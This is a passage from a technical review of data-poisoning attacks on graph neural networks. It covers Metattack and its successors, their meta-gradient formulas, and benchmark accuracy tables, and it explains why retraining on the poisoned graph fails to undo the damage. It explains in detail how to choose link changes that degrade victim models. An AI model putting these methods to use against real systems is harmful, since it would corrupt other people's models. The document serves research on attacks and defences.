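In the toy model, a false link of strength $a$ gives $h = (1-a)/(1+a)$, which has slope −2 at $a = 0$. Each of the ten steps adds $0.1 \times (-2)$ to the derivative of the weight, for a total of −2. The meta-gradient correctly predicts that the link is harmful, but it predicts a fall of 2 in the weight when the true fall is 1. The ordinary gradient also overestimated the harm in the plain-average example.

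### Choosing the links

Metattack has two versions, which handle the missing labels in the two ways described earlier. Meta-Train uses the known labels, so $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = -\mathcal L_{\text{train}}$. Meta-Self uses the surrogate's predicted labels, so $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = -\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$. In both versions the surrogate trains only on the known labels. The surrogate is the linearised GCN that Nettack uses, except that it keeps the softmax.

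Meta-Self works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and store its predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph.
3. Calculate the meta-gradient of $\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$ for every pair of nodes. Reverse its sign for pairs that already share a link, since the only possible change there is a removal.
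4. Add or remove the link with the highest value that the limits allow, then return to step 2.

The attacker's changes must pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution and may not remove any node's last link. With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the attacker trains the surrogate 399 times after the initial run.

Unrolling requires the attacker to store the weights from every training step and calculate second derivatives. Zügner and Günnemann tested two shortcuts. The first-order approximation treats the final weights as constants, which removes the term for the effect through training. This is close to attacking a fixed surrogate, although the attacker still retrains it after each change. The other shortcut adds up the gradients of the loss with respect to the links at every training step, treating the weights at each step as constants:

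$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A)) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A\mathcal L_{\text{self}}(f_{\tilde\theta_t}(A))\Big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta_t$ are weights treated as constants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between known and predicted labels. This approximation favours links that raise the loss throughout training.

### Accuracy after the attack

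Zügner and Günnemann made five random splits of each graph's nodes, with 10% labelled in each split, and trained each victim model ten times on every altered graph. The table shows accuracy (%) on the unlabelled nodes, converted from the paper's error rates. The percentages in the headings are the share of links changed.

| Graph and victim | Clean | Meta-Self, 1% | Meta-Self, 5% | Meta-Self, 10% | Meta-Train, 5% | Meta-Train, 10% |
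|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 83.4 | 83.0 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| Cora-ML, Column Network | 82.7 | 82.1 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 78.3 | 75.1 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 79.7 | 78.9 | 71.9 | 63.0 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 71.5 | 70.8 | 65.4 | 61.4 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 71.7 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 65.2 | 64.8 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
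| Polblogs, GCN | 93.6 | 88.6 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 71.3 |
| Polblogs, Column Network | 92.4 | 89.3 | 82.1 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 67.1 |
| Polblogs, DeepWalk | 94.7 | 93.4 | 41.0 | 39.3 | 85.5 | 26.3 |

With 1% of links changed, accuracy on the two citation networks fell by less than one percentage point. At 5%, the attack clearly harmed models other than the surrogate, but by very different amounts. DeepWalk's accuracy did not fall on Citeseer but dropped to 41% on Polblogs, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Column Networks generally lost less accuracy than the GCN, which more closely resembles the surrogate.

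Predicted labels were usually more useful to the attacker than known ones at a 5% perturbation rate. At 10% the results were mixed, and Meta-Train, which uses the known labels, did more damage to all three victim models on Polblogs.

On Citeseer, a 5% budget was enough to make the GCN and the Column Network less accurate than a logistic regression that used the papers' words and ignored the links between papers. On the clean graph, both had been more accurate than the logistic regression.

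Mixing classes doesn't explain the damage by itself. Zügner and Günnemann also ran DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which randomly removes links within a class and adds links between classes. DICE uses the true labels of every node, including those in the test set, but changing 5% of the links lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML only from 83.4% to 82.0%.

The attack was weaker when the attacker saw only part of the graph. Zügner and Günnemann ran it on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, then copied the changes into the full graph. With a 10% budget, GCN accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 78.8%, compared with 65.5% when the attacker saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 71.3%, which is within the margin of error. The version of the attack with summed gradients lowered it to 69.1%.

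### The same budget without the training term

The comparison with the first-order approximation comes closest to isolating how much an attack gains from modelling the training process. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of graph and victim model at a 5% budget. The last column excludes DeepWalk on Polblogs, where Meta-Self's result is extreme.

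| Attack | All nine | Without DeepWalk on Polblogs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order approximation | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DICE | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Summed gradients, known labels | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Summed gradients, known and predicted labels | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Meta-Train | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Meta-Self | 12.1 | 6.9 |

Without the training term, the attack did less damage than random changes made with knowledge of the labels. In the last column, summing gradients over training produced about two thirds of Meta-Self's effect. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require second derivatives.

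Differentiating exactly through more training steps did not always strengthen the attack. When Zügner and Günnemann cut the surrogate's training from 100 steps to 10, Meta-Self did more damage in four of the nine cases and less in five. On Cora-ML, GCN accuracy fell to 70.3% with 10 steps and 75.5% with 100. On Polblogs, it fell to 82.6% with 10 steps and 77.5% with 100.

Nettack is a stronger fixed-surrogate attack than the first-order approximation. To use it against a whole graph, Zügner and Günnemann picked a random unlabelled node for each change and attacked it with Nettack. On Citeseer with a 5% budget, this lowered GCN accuracy to 68.1%, compared with 65.4% for Meta-Self. Nettack was more effective against DeepWalk, whose accuracy was 58.8% under Nettack and 65.4% under Meta-Self. Even DICE lowered DeepWalk's accuracy to 60.9%. Modelling the training of a GCN therefore helped against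 graph networks on Citeseer, but not against DeepWalk, which learns in a different way.

### Solving the training problem in advance

DeepWalk learns an embedding for each node, a short list of numbers that describes the node's place in the graph, by sampling random walks, and an attacker can't differentiate through the sampling. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) avoids the sampling by using an earlier result that DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix.

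That matrix is $\hat M = \log(\max(M, 1))$, applied to each entry, where

$$M = \frac{\operatorname{vol}(A)}{m\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{m} P^r\right)D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A$$

Here $D$ holds the nodes' degrees, $\operatorname{vol}(A)$ is their sum, and $P$ gives the probabilities of a random walk's next step. The window size $m$ is how far apart two nodes on a walk can be and still count as neighbours, and $b$ is the number of random nodes that DeepWalk contrasts with each real neighbour. The best embedding with $K$ numbers per node keeps the $K$ largest singular values $\sigma_p$ of $\hat M$, which measure how much of the matrix each dimension captures. The loss after training is what remains:

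$$\mathcal L = \Big(\sum_{p > K}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

This formula already contains the result of training, so the bilevel problem becomes an ordinary one. Recalculating the singular values for every possible link would still take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead estimate how a change shifts the eigenvalues of the problem $Au = \lambda Du$. For nodes $i$ and $j$, the shift is approximately

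$$\Delta\lambda = \Delta w\,\big(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2 + u_j^2)\big)$$

where $\Delta w$ is 1 for an added link and −1 for a removed one. Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$ and the eigenvector is positive in one cluster of nodes and negative in another. A new link between nodes with entries 0.1 and −0.1 shifts the eigenvalue by −0.038. A new link between two nodes with entries of 0.1 shifts it by only 0.002.

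The shifted eigenvalues give upper bounds on the singular values of $M$, and the attacker uses these bounds to estimate the loss. Although the estimate leaves out the logarithm, its correlation with the true loss was 0.90 over 20,000 random changes to Cora-ML, compared with 0.11 for an estimate based on gradients. The attack scored the changes in seconds, and it needs no labels.

To test transfer, Bojchevski and Günnemann removed the 250 or 500 links with the highest scores and trained six methods on the result. As a baseline, they instead chose links by a standard measure of centrality. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

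| Graph and links removed | Choice of links | DeepWalk, factorised | DeepWalk, sampled | node2vec | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 250 (3.1%) | Attack | −3.59 | −3.97 | −2.04 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora-ML, 250 (3.1%) | Baseline | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.57 | −0.86 | −1.23 | −6.33 |
| Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | Attack | −5.22 | −4.71 | −3.48 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
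| Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | Baseline | −0.71 | −1.22 | −0.64 | −0.51 | −2.69 | −0.64 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | Attack | −7.59 | −5.73 | −6.45 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 250 (6.8%) | Baseline | −0.40 | −1.16 | −0.26 | +0.11 | −1.08 | −0.70 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | Attack | −9.68 | −11.47 | −10.24 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |
| Citeseer, 500 (13.6%) | Baseline | −2.15 | −2.33 | −1.01 | +0.38 | −3.15 | −1.40 |

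Node2vec is similar to DeepWalk but uses a different rule for its walks. Label propagation spreads the known labels along links without learning an embedding. The attack did more damage than the baseline in 23 of the 24 comparisons.

The exception is the GCN on Cora-ML with 250 links removed, where the baseline did almost twice as much damage as the attack. Doubling the number of removed links unexpectedly reduced the attack's damage from 3.34 points to 2.33 and the baseline's from 6.33 to 0.64. The longer list of links should include the shorter one, so these drops probably reflect chance variation in training. Bojchevski and Günnemann report no margins of error for these figures. Transfer to the GCN is clearer on Citeseer, and the evidence for the other embedding methods and label propagation is consistent on both graphs.

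### A bias towards labelled nodes

Later researchers found that attacks guided by meta-gradients leave most of the graph almost untouched. Yoon, In and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective*, counted the links that Metattack added or removed on Citeseer with 10% of nodes labelled and a 5% budget. On average, 182 of these links involved at least one labelled node and 0.5 were between two unlabelled nodes. If the attacker picked pairs of nodes at random, only about 19% would include a labelled node.

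The term that makes the attack strong also causes this. The surrogate's training loss covers only labelled nodes, so a link changes the learned weights only if it affects a labelled node's output. Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by training the surrogate once and then fixing its weights. With fixed weights, the attack changed more links between unlabelled nodes but lowered accuracy much less than Metattack did.

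Their solution, Metacon, keeps the training term but gives unlabelled nodes a role in it. The attacker makes a second copy of the graph with some links randomly dropped. The surrogate then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sur}} = \mathcal L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual loss on labelled nodes. The contrastive loss $\mathcal L_{\text{con}}$ is low when the surrogate makes similar predictions for the same node in both copies and different predictions for different nodes. Metacon-S compares every pair of nodes. Metacon-D obtains a similar effect more cheaply by comparing the columns of the prediction table, one for each class.

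Both versions used a linearised GCN to choose which links to change. The table shows accuracy (%) for two other architectures after 5% of links had changed. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Graph and victim | Clean | Metattack | Metacon-S | Metacon-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 81.6 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.9 |
| Cora, GAT | 83.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
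| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 72.7 | 69.4 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 73.5 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| Polblogs, GraphSAGE | 95.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.9 |
| Polblogs, GAT | 94.9 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| Cora-ML, GraphSAGE | 84.5 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Cora-ML, GAT | 85.2 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 78.9 |

Metacon did up to three points more damage than Metattack on the citation networks and slightly less on Polblogs. Many of the differences are about as large as the standard deviation across five runs. Against three GNNs designed to resist attacks, the improvement was at most 1.4 points.

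Spreading changes more evenly isn't enough to make an attack strong. An attack that used projected gradient descent (PGD) without meta-gradients put most of its changes between unlabelled nodes, but with a cross-entropy loss it left GCN accuracy on Cora at 83.7%, about the same as on the clean graph. Yoon and colleagues also trained the surrogate to predict links, which involves unlabelled nodes too, but this made Metattack weaker on three of the four graphs. The surrogate's extra task therefore has to resemble the victim's.

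### Budget spent on nodes that are already wrong

Metattack measures success with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $q$ that the surrogate gives a node's original class. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, pointed out that the slope of this loss has magnitude $1/q$. A node at $q = 0.1$ therefore gets four times the weight of a node at 0.4 even if the surrogate already misclassifies it, so Metattack keeps using up changes on such nodes. Their attack, GraD, lowers $q$ itself rather than its logarithm, which removes the extra weight.

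Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, identified two further problems, both in the predicted labels. The labels are hard, so a node that the surrogate assigns to a class with 51% probability counts the same as one at 99%. They also come from the clean graph and never change, so they become outdated as the attacker alters more links.

Their attack, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. A teacher, first trained on the clean graph, supplies a full set of class probabilities $p$ for each node. A student, trained on the current altered graph, supplies probabilities $q$. The attacker chooses links that increase the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

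$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} = \frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i \in V_U}\sum_c q_{ic}\log\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}}$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. After each change, the teacher takes one small training step using the student's gradient, then makes new predictions on the altered graph. It therefore adapts gradually without becoming a copy of the student.

The three losses direct the attacker towards different nodes. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to a node's class scores, for an example with two classes where the teacher gives the original class a probability of 0.95.

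| Student's probability for the original class | Cross-entropy | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Cross-entropy puts the most weight on nodes that are already misclassified with high confidence. GraD and MetaDist focus on nodes with uncertain predictions, and MetaDist also keeps pushing a node after its prediction has changed. Peng and Xu found that the errors MetaDist caused were mostly confident, while many of those GraD caused were close to the decision boundary.

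They reran the earlier attacks with a 5% budget, using a GCN as the surrogate and training each victim ten times. The table shows the victims' accuracy as a percentage.

| Graph and victim | Clean | Metattack | GraD | MetaDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 82.8 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Cora, GAT | 84.4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 72.1 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 57.6 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 73.3 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
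| Polblogs, GCN | 95.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Polblogs, GAT | 95.4 | 88.2 | 85.4 | 75.6 |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 85.6 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Cora-ML, GAT | 85.6 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |

MetaDist reduced the accuracy of both victim models the most on every graph, though on Cora-ML an earlier attack, AtkSE, lowered GAT to practically the same accuracy. On average, MetaDist reduced accuracy by 8.8 points more than Metattack on the GCN and 6.6 points more on GAT, so most of the improvement carried over to a different architecture.

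MetaDist also did more damage than Metattack to models with built-in defences. One of these, ProGNN, is designed to repair the graph during training. Its accuracy on Polblogs fell from 95.6% to 94.3% under Metattack and to 85.6% under MetaDist. On Cora, it fell from 85.0% to 81.9% and 78.7%, respectively.

Stale labels seem to have mattered less than the choice of divergence. When Peng and Xu kept the teacher fixed, GCN accuracy after the attack was 1.1 to 4.4 points higher. Replacing the reverse divergence with the ordinary one raised it by 4.8 to 9.8 points. With a fixed teacher, MetaDist did more damage than GraD, which uses hard labels, on three of the four graphs, but less on Citeseer. Peng and Xu suggest that the changing teacher also improves transfer, but they tested a fixed teacher only on the GCN.

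Wrong labels may matter more as the budget grows. Zügner and Günnemann ran a version of Metattack that used the true labels of all nodes. It did slightly less damage on average than Meta-Self with a 5% budget, but more in all nine cases with a 10% budget.

### Unstable gradients

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph with different starting weights and compared the gradients for two links. The averages were about 0.007 and 0.004, but the gradients varied enough between runs that a single run could rank the links in the wrong order. Metattack retrains from new random weights before every change, so it bases each choice on a single run.

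AtkSE adds a fraction of the previous round's gradient to the current one, which smooths out some of the variation in the gradient without extra training. For the most promising candidates only, it also measures the gradient at several strengths between no link and a full link. In the plain-average example, the first false link lowers the score by 0.50. Averaging the slope at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives an estimate of 0.46, which is closer than the 0.67 given by the slope at zero.

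More reliable gradients didn't consistently make the attack stronger. In Peng and Xu's tests, AtkSE did more damage than Metattack to the GCN on three graphs but less on Cora. Yoon and colleagues found AtkSE weaker than Metattack on all four graphs. The two studies also report different results for GraD, which lowered GCN accuracy on Cora to 69.5% in one and 76.8% in the other. Differences in the surrogate, the choice of labelled nodes or the tuning could explain these discrepancies, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

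### Cost and benefit

Metattack has to evaluate every pair of nodes and store the surrogate's weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could handle about 20,000 nodes. Yoon and colleagues found that a single change took 5.5 GB of memory on their 2,485-node version of Cora. Metacon-D needed 6.3 GB and Metacon-S 22.4 GB.

For larger graphs, the attacker can use approximations. With summed gradients, Zügner and Günnemann lowered GCN accuracy on Pubmed from 86.2% to 83.6%, compared with 84.7% for DICE. Yoon and colleagues attacked Reddit, a graph with 231,443 nodes, by dividing it into pieces of up to 3,000 nodes. They changed only 0.05% of its links, and accuracy fell from 95.17% to 94.94% under Metacon-D.

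Calculating the meta-gradient once, instead of after every change, also saves computation. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) did this for models that predict missing links in *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*. By changing 1% of the links in Cora, they made the victim predict a chosen false link in all 20 attempts, compared with 13 of 20 for Metattack. The surrogate and victim were both variational graph auto-encoders, so the result shows transfer between separately trained models of the same type but doesn't show whether the attack transfers between architectures.

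Attacks that use a fixed surrogate can also be stronger than the first-order approximation. PGD lets links take fractional values, uses a trained surrogate to adjust many of them together, and then converts them to whole links. Yoon et al. and Peng and Xu each compared it with Metattack at a 5% budget. The table shows the average fall in accuracy over four graphs, in percentage points, for the stronger version of PGD, whose loss is based on the classification margin.

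| Study and victim | PGD | Metattack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, GCN | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| 2024, GraphSAGE | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 2024, GAT | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 2026, GCN | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 2026, GAT | 3.6 | 3.6 |

These attacks differ in their losses, search methods and treatment of training, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the training term alone. But the gap is widest when the victim is a GCN like the surrogate. On GAT, it is about one point in the 2024 study and disappears in the 2026 study, where PGD did more damage than Metattack on Citeseer and Polblogs. An attacker who expects the victim's architecture to differ from the surrogate's may therefore gain little from the original meta-gradient. MetaDist, which keeps the meta-gradient but changes the loss and the labels, lowered GAT's accuracy by an average of 10.2 points in the same tests.

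## Why does retraining on the perturbed graph not undo the damage?

Adversarial training and poisoning both train a model on false links, but adversarial training makes the model more robust while poisoning makes it worse. A poisoning attacker chooses the links before the victim starts training, and they stay in the graph, whereas in adversarial training the attacker keeps choosing new ones as the model changes.

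### A moving attack and a fixed one

For a graph network, adversarial training means solving

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)}\; \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y_i$ is the correct label of node $i$, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker may produce. In practice, as Gosch and colleagues describe in their work on adversarial training, the developer attacks the current model, takes one training step on the resulting graph, and then attacks the updated model. The aim is to resist evasion, so the model has to cope with changes it has not seen before.

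Nettack and Metattack also leave the labels correct, but they pair them with false neighbourhoods, and the victim model trains on these same misleading pairs at every step.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives each node the score $ux + vm$, where $x$ is the node's own feature and $m$ is the average feature of its neighbours. A positive score means class A. Every node in class A has $x = 1$, and its real neighbours give $m = 1$. The weights $u$ and $v$ start at 0, and each training step on a labelled node from class A raises $u$ by $0.1x$ and $v$ by $0.1m$. The attacker can give this labelled node false neighbours that make $m = -1$. The table shows the model after ten steps.

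| Training | $u$ | $v$ | Score of a class A node with real neighbours | Score with false neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed poisoned graph | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model trained on the poisoned graph adapts to the false links by learning to treat a neighbour's class as evidence that a node belongs to a different class. This works perfectly for the labelled nodes, but the unlabelled nodes still have their real neighbours, so the model can no longer classify them correctly.

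During adversarial training, the attacker responds to a negative $v$ by restoring the real neighbours, which pushes $v$ back up. No single rule about neighbours works for long, so $v$ ends at 0 and the model relies on the node's own feature.

A GCN can't make this adjustment as easily because it averages a node with its neighbours using fixed weights. Gosch and colleagues therefore also used GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance. On Citeseer, with an attack that changed 10% of links, adversarial training raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for a GCN and 12 for GPRGNN.

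Adversarial training can also make a model rely too little on the graph. When Gosch and colleagues let the training attacker rewire neighbourhoods without a limit per node, GPRGNN learned to almost ignore the links in a small social network. The 2024 paper *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* reports that adversarial training can lead graph models to learn incorrect information.

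### Why training last is not enough

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, treated poisoning and adversarial training as the same game played in a different order. If $\mathcal L$ is the model's loss, their result is equivalent to

$$\max_{\hat G}\,\min_\theta\, \mathcal L(\hat G, \theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta\,\max_{\hat G}\, \mathcal L(\hat G, \theta)$$

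On the left side of the inequality, the attacker fixes the graph and the model then trains on it, as in poisoning. On the right side, the model's weights are fixed first and the attacker then responds, as in adversarial training. By the inequality, a model does at least as well when its weights are chosen last, so it seems that retraining should help.

The inequality holds only if the model is trained on the same loss that the attacker targets. In practice, training reduces the victim model's loss on the labelled nodes, while the attacker wants errors on the unlabelled ones. In the example above, the labelled node's score after training is 2 on both the clean graph and the poisoned one. Training therefore fits that node equally well on both graphs, even though the unlabelled nodes' score falls from 2 to 0 on the poisoned one.

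High training accuracy doesn't show that a graph is clean. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) replaced Cora's labels with random ones, and a two-layer GCN still reached nearly 100% training accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also measured the error before and after retraining, with 5% of links changed. On Cora, a GCN misclassified 18.2% of test nodes on the clean graph. Metattack raised this to 22.7% with fixed weights and 29.6% after retraining. On Citeseer, the error rose from 28.9% to 31.2% with fixed weights and 39.7% after retraining. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not quite fair, because their retraining procedure may have produced poor weights.

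Adversarial training reduced the error on Cora under a PGD attack from 28.0% to 22.0% and left the error on the clean graph almost unchanged. The protection depended heavily on the share of links changed during training. When a model trained against changes to 5% of links faced an attack that changed 10%, its error was 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for an ordinary model.

### Separating the false links from the learned weights

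To separate the harm that false links do at prediction from the harm they do through the learned weights, let $a(G, \theta)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ when it predicts on graph $G$. With $\hat G$ for the poisoned graph and $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from it, the total loss of accuracy is

$$a(G,\theta) - a(\hat G,\hat\theta) = \big[a(G,\theta) - a(\hat G,\theta)\big] + \big[a(\hat G,\theta) - a(\hat G,\hat\theta)\big]$$

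The left bracket is the damage that false links do to a model with clean weights, which is ordinary evasion. The right bracket is the further damage from training on the poisoned graph.

The table shows the accuracy Zügner and Günnemann measured for all four combinations on Cora-ML after Metattack, their attack on the training process, had changed 25% of the links.

| Graph used for prediction | Weights learned from the clean graph | Weights learned from the poisoned graph |
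|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 52% |
| Poisoned | 83% | 49% |

With weights trained on the clean graph, the false links lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Switching to weights trained on the poisoned graph lowered it by another 34. Restoring the clean graph without retraining recovered only 3 of the 36 points lost. Someone who discovers such an attack after training therefore has to remove the false links and train the model again.

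The result comes from one graph and a 25% budget, while researchers commonly use 5%. The attack was also designed to exploit training, so the result doesn't show that weights cause most of the damage in every poisoning attack.

The location of Metattack's changes helps explain the result. Almost all of them involve a labelled node, as the Citeseer counts by Yoon and colleagues showed. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found that when Metattack changed 20% of links overall, it made more changes between labelled nodes than there had been links between them (a rate above 100%). *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense from a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported the same pattern for gradient-based poisoning, with nearly all changes around training nodes.

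Many unlabelled nodes therefore keep most of their real neighbours, so a model with clean weights can still classify them, but a model trained on the labelled nodes' altered neighbourhoods can't, like the poisoned model in the small example.

### When most of the harm happens at prediction

Nettack's direct attack adds false links to the target itself and does not account for how retraining will change the weights, so we expect most of the damage to appear before retraining.

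The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows this comparison because it tests the same changes on a fixed model and on a retrained one. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one link was changed. The SGA attack searches only a small part of the graph around the target, so it can handle larger graphs. Nettack was too slow for the largest graph.

| Graph | Links | Nettack, fixed model | Nettack, retrained | SGA, fixed model | SGA, retrained |
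|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,668 | 28.1% | 36.4% | 23.5% | 25.2% |
| Cora | 5,069 | 29.6% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| Pubmed | 44,325 | 33.7% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| OGB-arXiv | 1,166,243 | – | – | 36.7% | 36.7% |

On every graph, the fixed model already made more than three quarters of the errors that the retrained model made. Retraining raised the error rate by as much as 8 percentage points on the two small graphs and by almost nothing on the two large ones. One false link can noticeably affect the learned weights in a graph with thousands of links, but probably not in one with a million. Even in the larger graph, the false link still affects the target's prediction because it is attached to the target.

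Some of the increase on small graphs may not be caused by the attack. Ngo and colleagues selected only targets that the original model classified correctly, and ten of every 50 were those with the narrowest margins. Another model trained on the same clean graph would probably misclassify some of these nodes. The benchmark procedure retrains models only on perturbed graphs, so it doesn't measure how many errors would have occurred without the attack.

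The same problem affects a result for RUNG, a graph network designed to resist attacks. On Squirrel, a graph where linked nodes often belong to different classes, every attack caused errors on less than 3% of targets before retraining and on 6% to 21% afterwards. The error rate for a simple attack that uses no surrogate rose from 2.1% to 11.3%. These increases may occur because RUNG learns harmful weights from a single false link, or because its predictions vary a lot between training runs.

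Retraining can also reduce the damage if the model has a defence that operates during training. On the three citation networks, defended models attacked with Nettack had an average error rate of 32.2% without retraining and 23.6% with it. For undefended models, the rate rose from 49.1% to 53.6% with retraining.

### Attacks that only just succeed

Retraining can restore a target's correct classification if the attack barely pushed it across the decision boundary. The new weights differ slightly from the old ones, so the target's margin also changes.

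For example, suppose retraining shifts each target's margin by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an attack leaves a target with a margin of −0.02, retraining makes the prediction correct again about 34% of the time. If the margin is −0.20, this happens only about 3 times in 100,000. Retraining can also cause errors on targets that narrowly survived the attack, so random variation doesn't necessarily make the victim safer overall.

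Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, tested an attack that should be especially sensitive to this problem. Their method, MiBTack, looks for the smallest number of link changes that makes a model misclassify a target:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{margin}(\delta) < -\gamma$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ is the number of changed links, and $\gamma$ is how far past the decision boundary the target must go, measured as a difference between class probabilities. The paper omits the minus sign from the condition, but its explanation matches the version above.

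MiBTack starts with a budget of one link and repeats these steps:

1. Treat links as numbers between 0 and 1, and use gradients to find the most harmful changes within the current budget.
2. Convert these to whole links and check whether the model misclassifies the target.
3. Lower the budget if it does, and raise it if it doesn't. Each adjustment is 10% of the budget or one link, whichever is larger.

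The adjustments become smaller as the search settles around the decision boundary. With $\gamma = 0$ and a fixed GCN, the attack succeeded on all 250 targets in each graph. It needed an average of 1.3 changes per target on Cora, 1.8 on Citeseer and 7.8 on Polblogs.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained three types of graph network on the perturbed versions of Cora and Citeseer. They raised the attack's margin $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy on the targets was close to zero at every value of $\gamma$, so retraining rescued few of them even when the attacker asked for no extra margin. Raising $\gamma$ tended to lower accuracy further, but the attack then needed more links.

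One likely reason is that an attacker can't change a fraction of a link. If changing one link is enough to cause an error, it may push the target farther past the decision boundary than the attacker needed. The attacker also knew the original model's weights, and the retrained model had the same architecture. The experiment therefore shows that these attacks still work after the weights change, but it didn't test them on a different architecture.

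### What changes when the test nodes are new

In the inductive setting, an attacker who poisons the training graph can't add false links to a particular future node, so an attack like Nettack can't use its most direct method. But the model still learns harmful weights from the poisoned graph, and these affect new nodes even if all of those nodes' links are real.

The closest match in Zügner and Günnemann's experiment is the model with poisoned weights on the clean graph, which had 52% accuracy. The match isn't exact because the test nodes were in the training graph. New nodes that link to old ones can also be affected by false links further away, since a two-layer GCN uses everything within two links.

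The inductive setting also gives a fairer test of adversarial training. In a transductive evasion test, a defender can store the clean graph and ignore later changes. Gosch and colleagues proved that this solves the adversarial training problem optimally if the model makes as few errors as possible on the clean graph. A high score in such a test can therefore come from remembering the clean graph instead of learning to handle false links.

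Self-training, a common technique for using unlabelled nodes, can have the same effect without a stored copy. The developer trains one model on the known labels, uses it to predict the remaining labels, and trains a second model on the known and predicted labels together. In the transductive setting, the first model makes its predictions on the clean graph, and these include labels for the test nodes. The second model can learn to reproduce the predicted labels from each node's own features, and will then give the same answers whatever the attacker does to the links.

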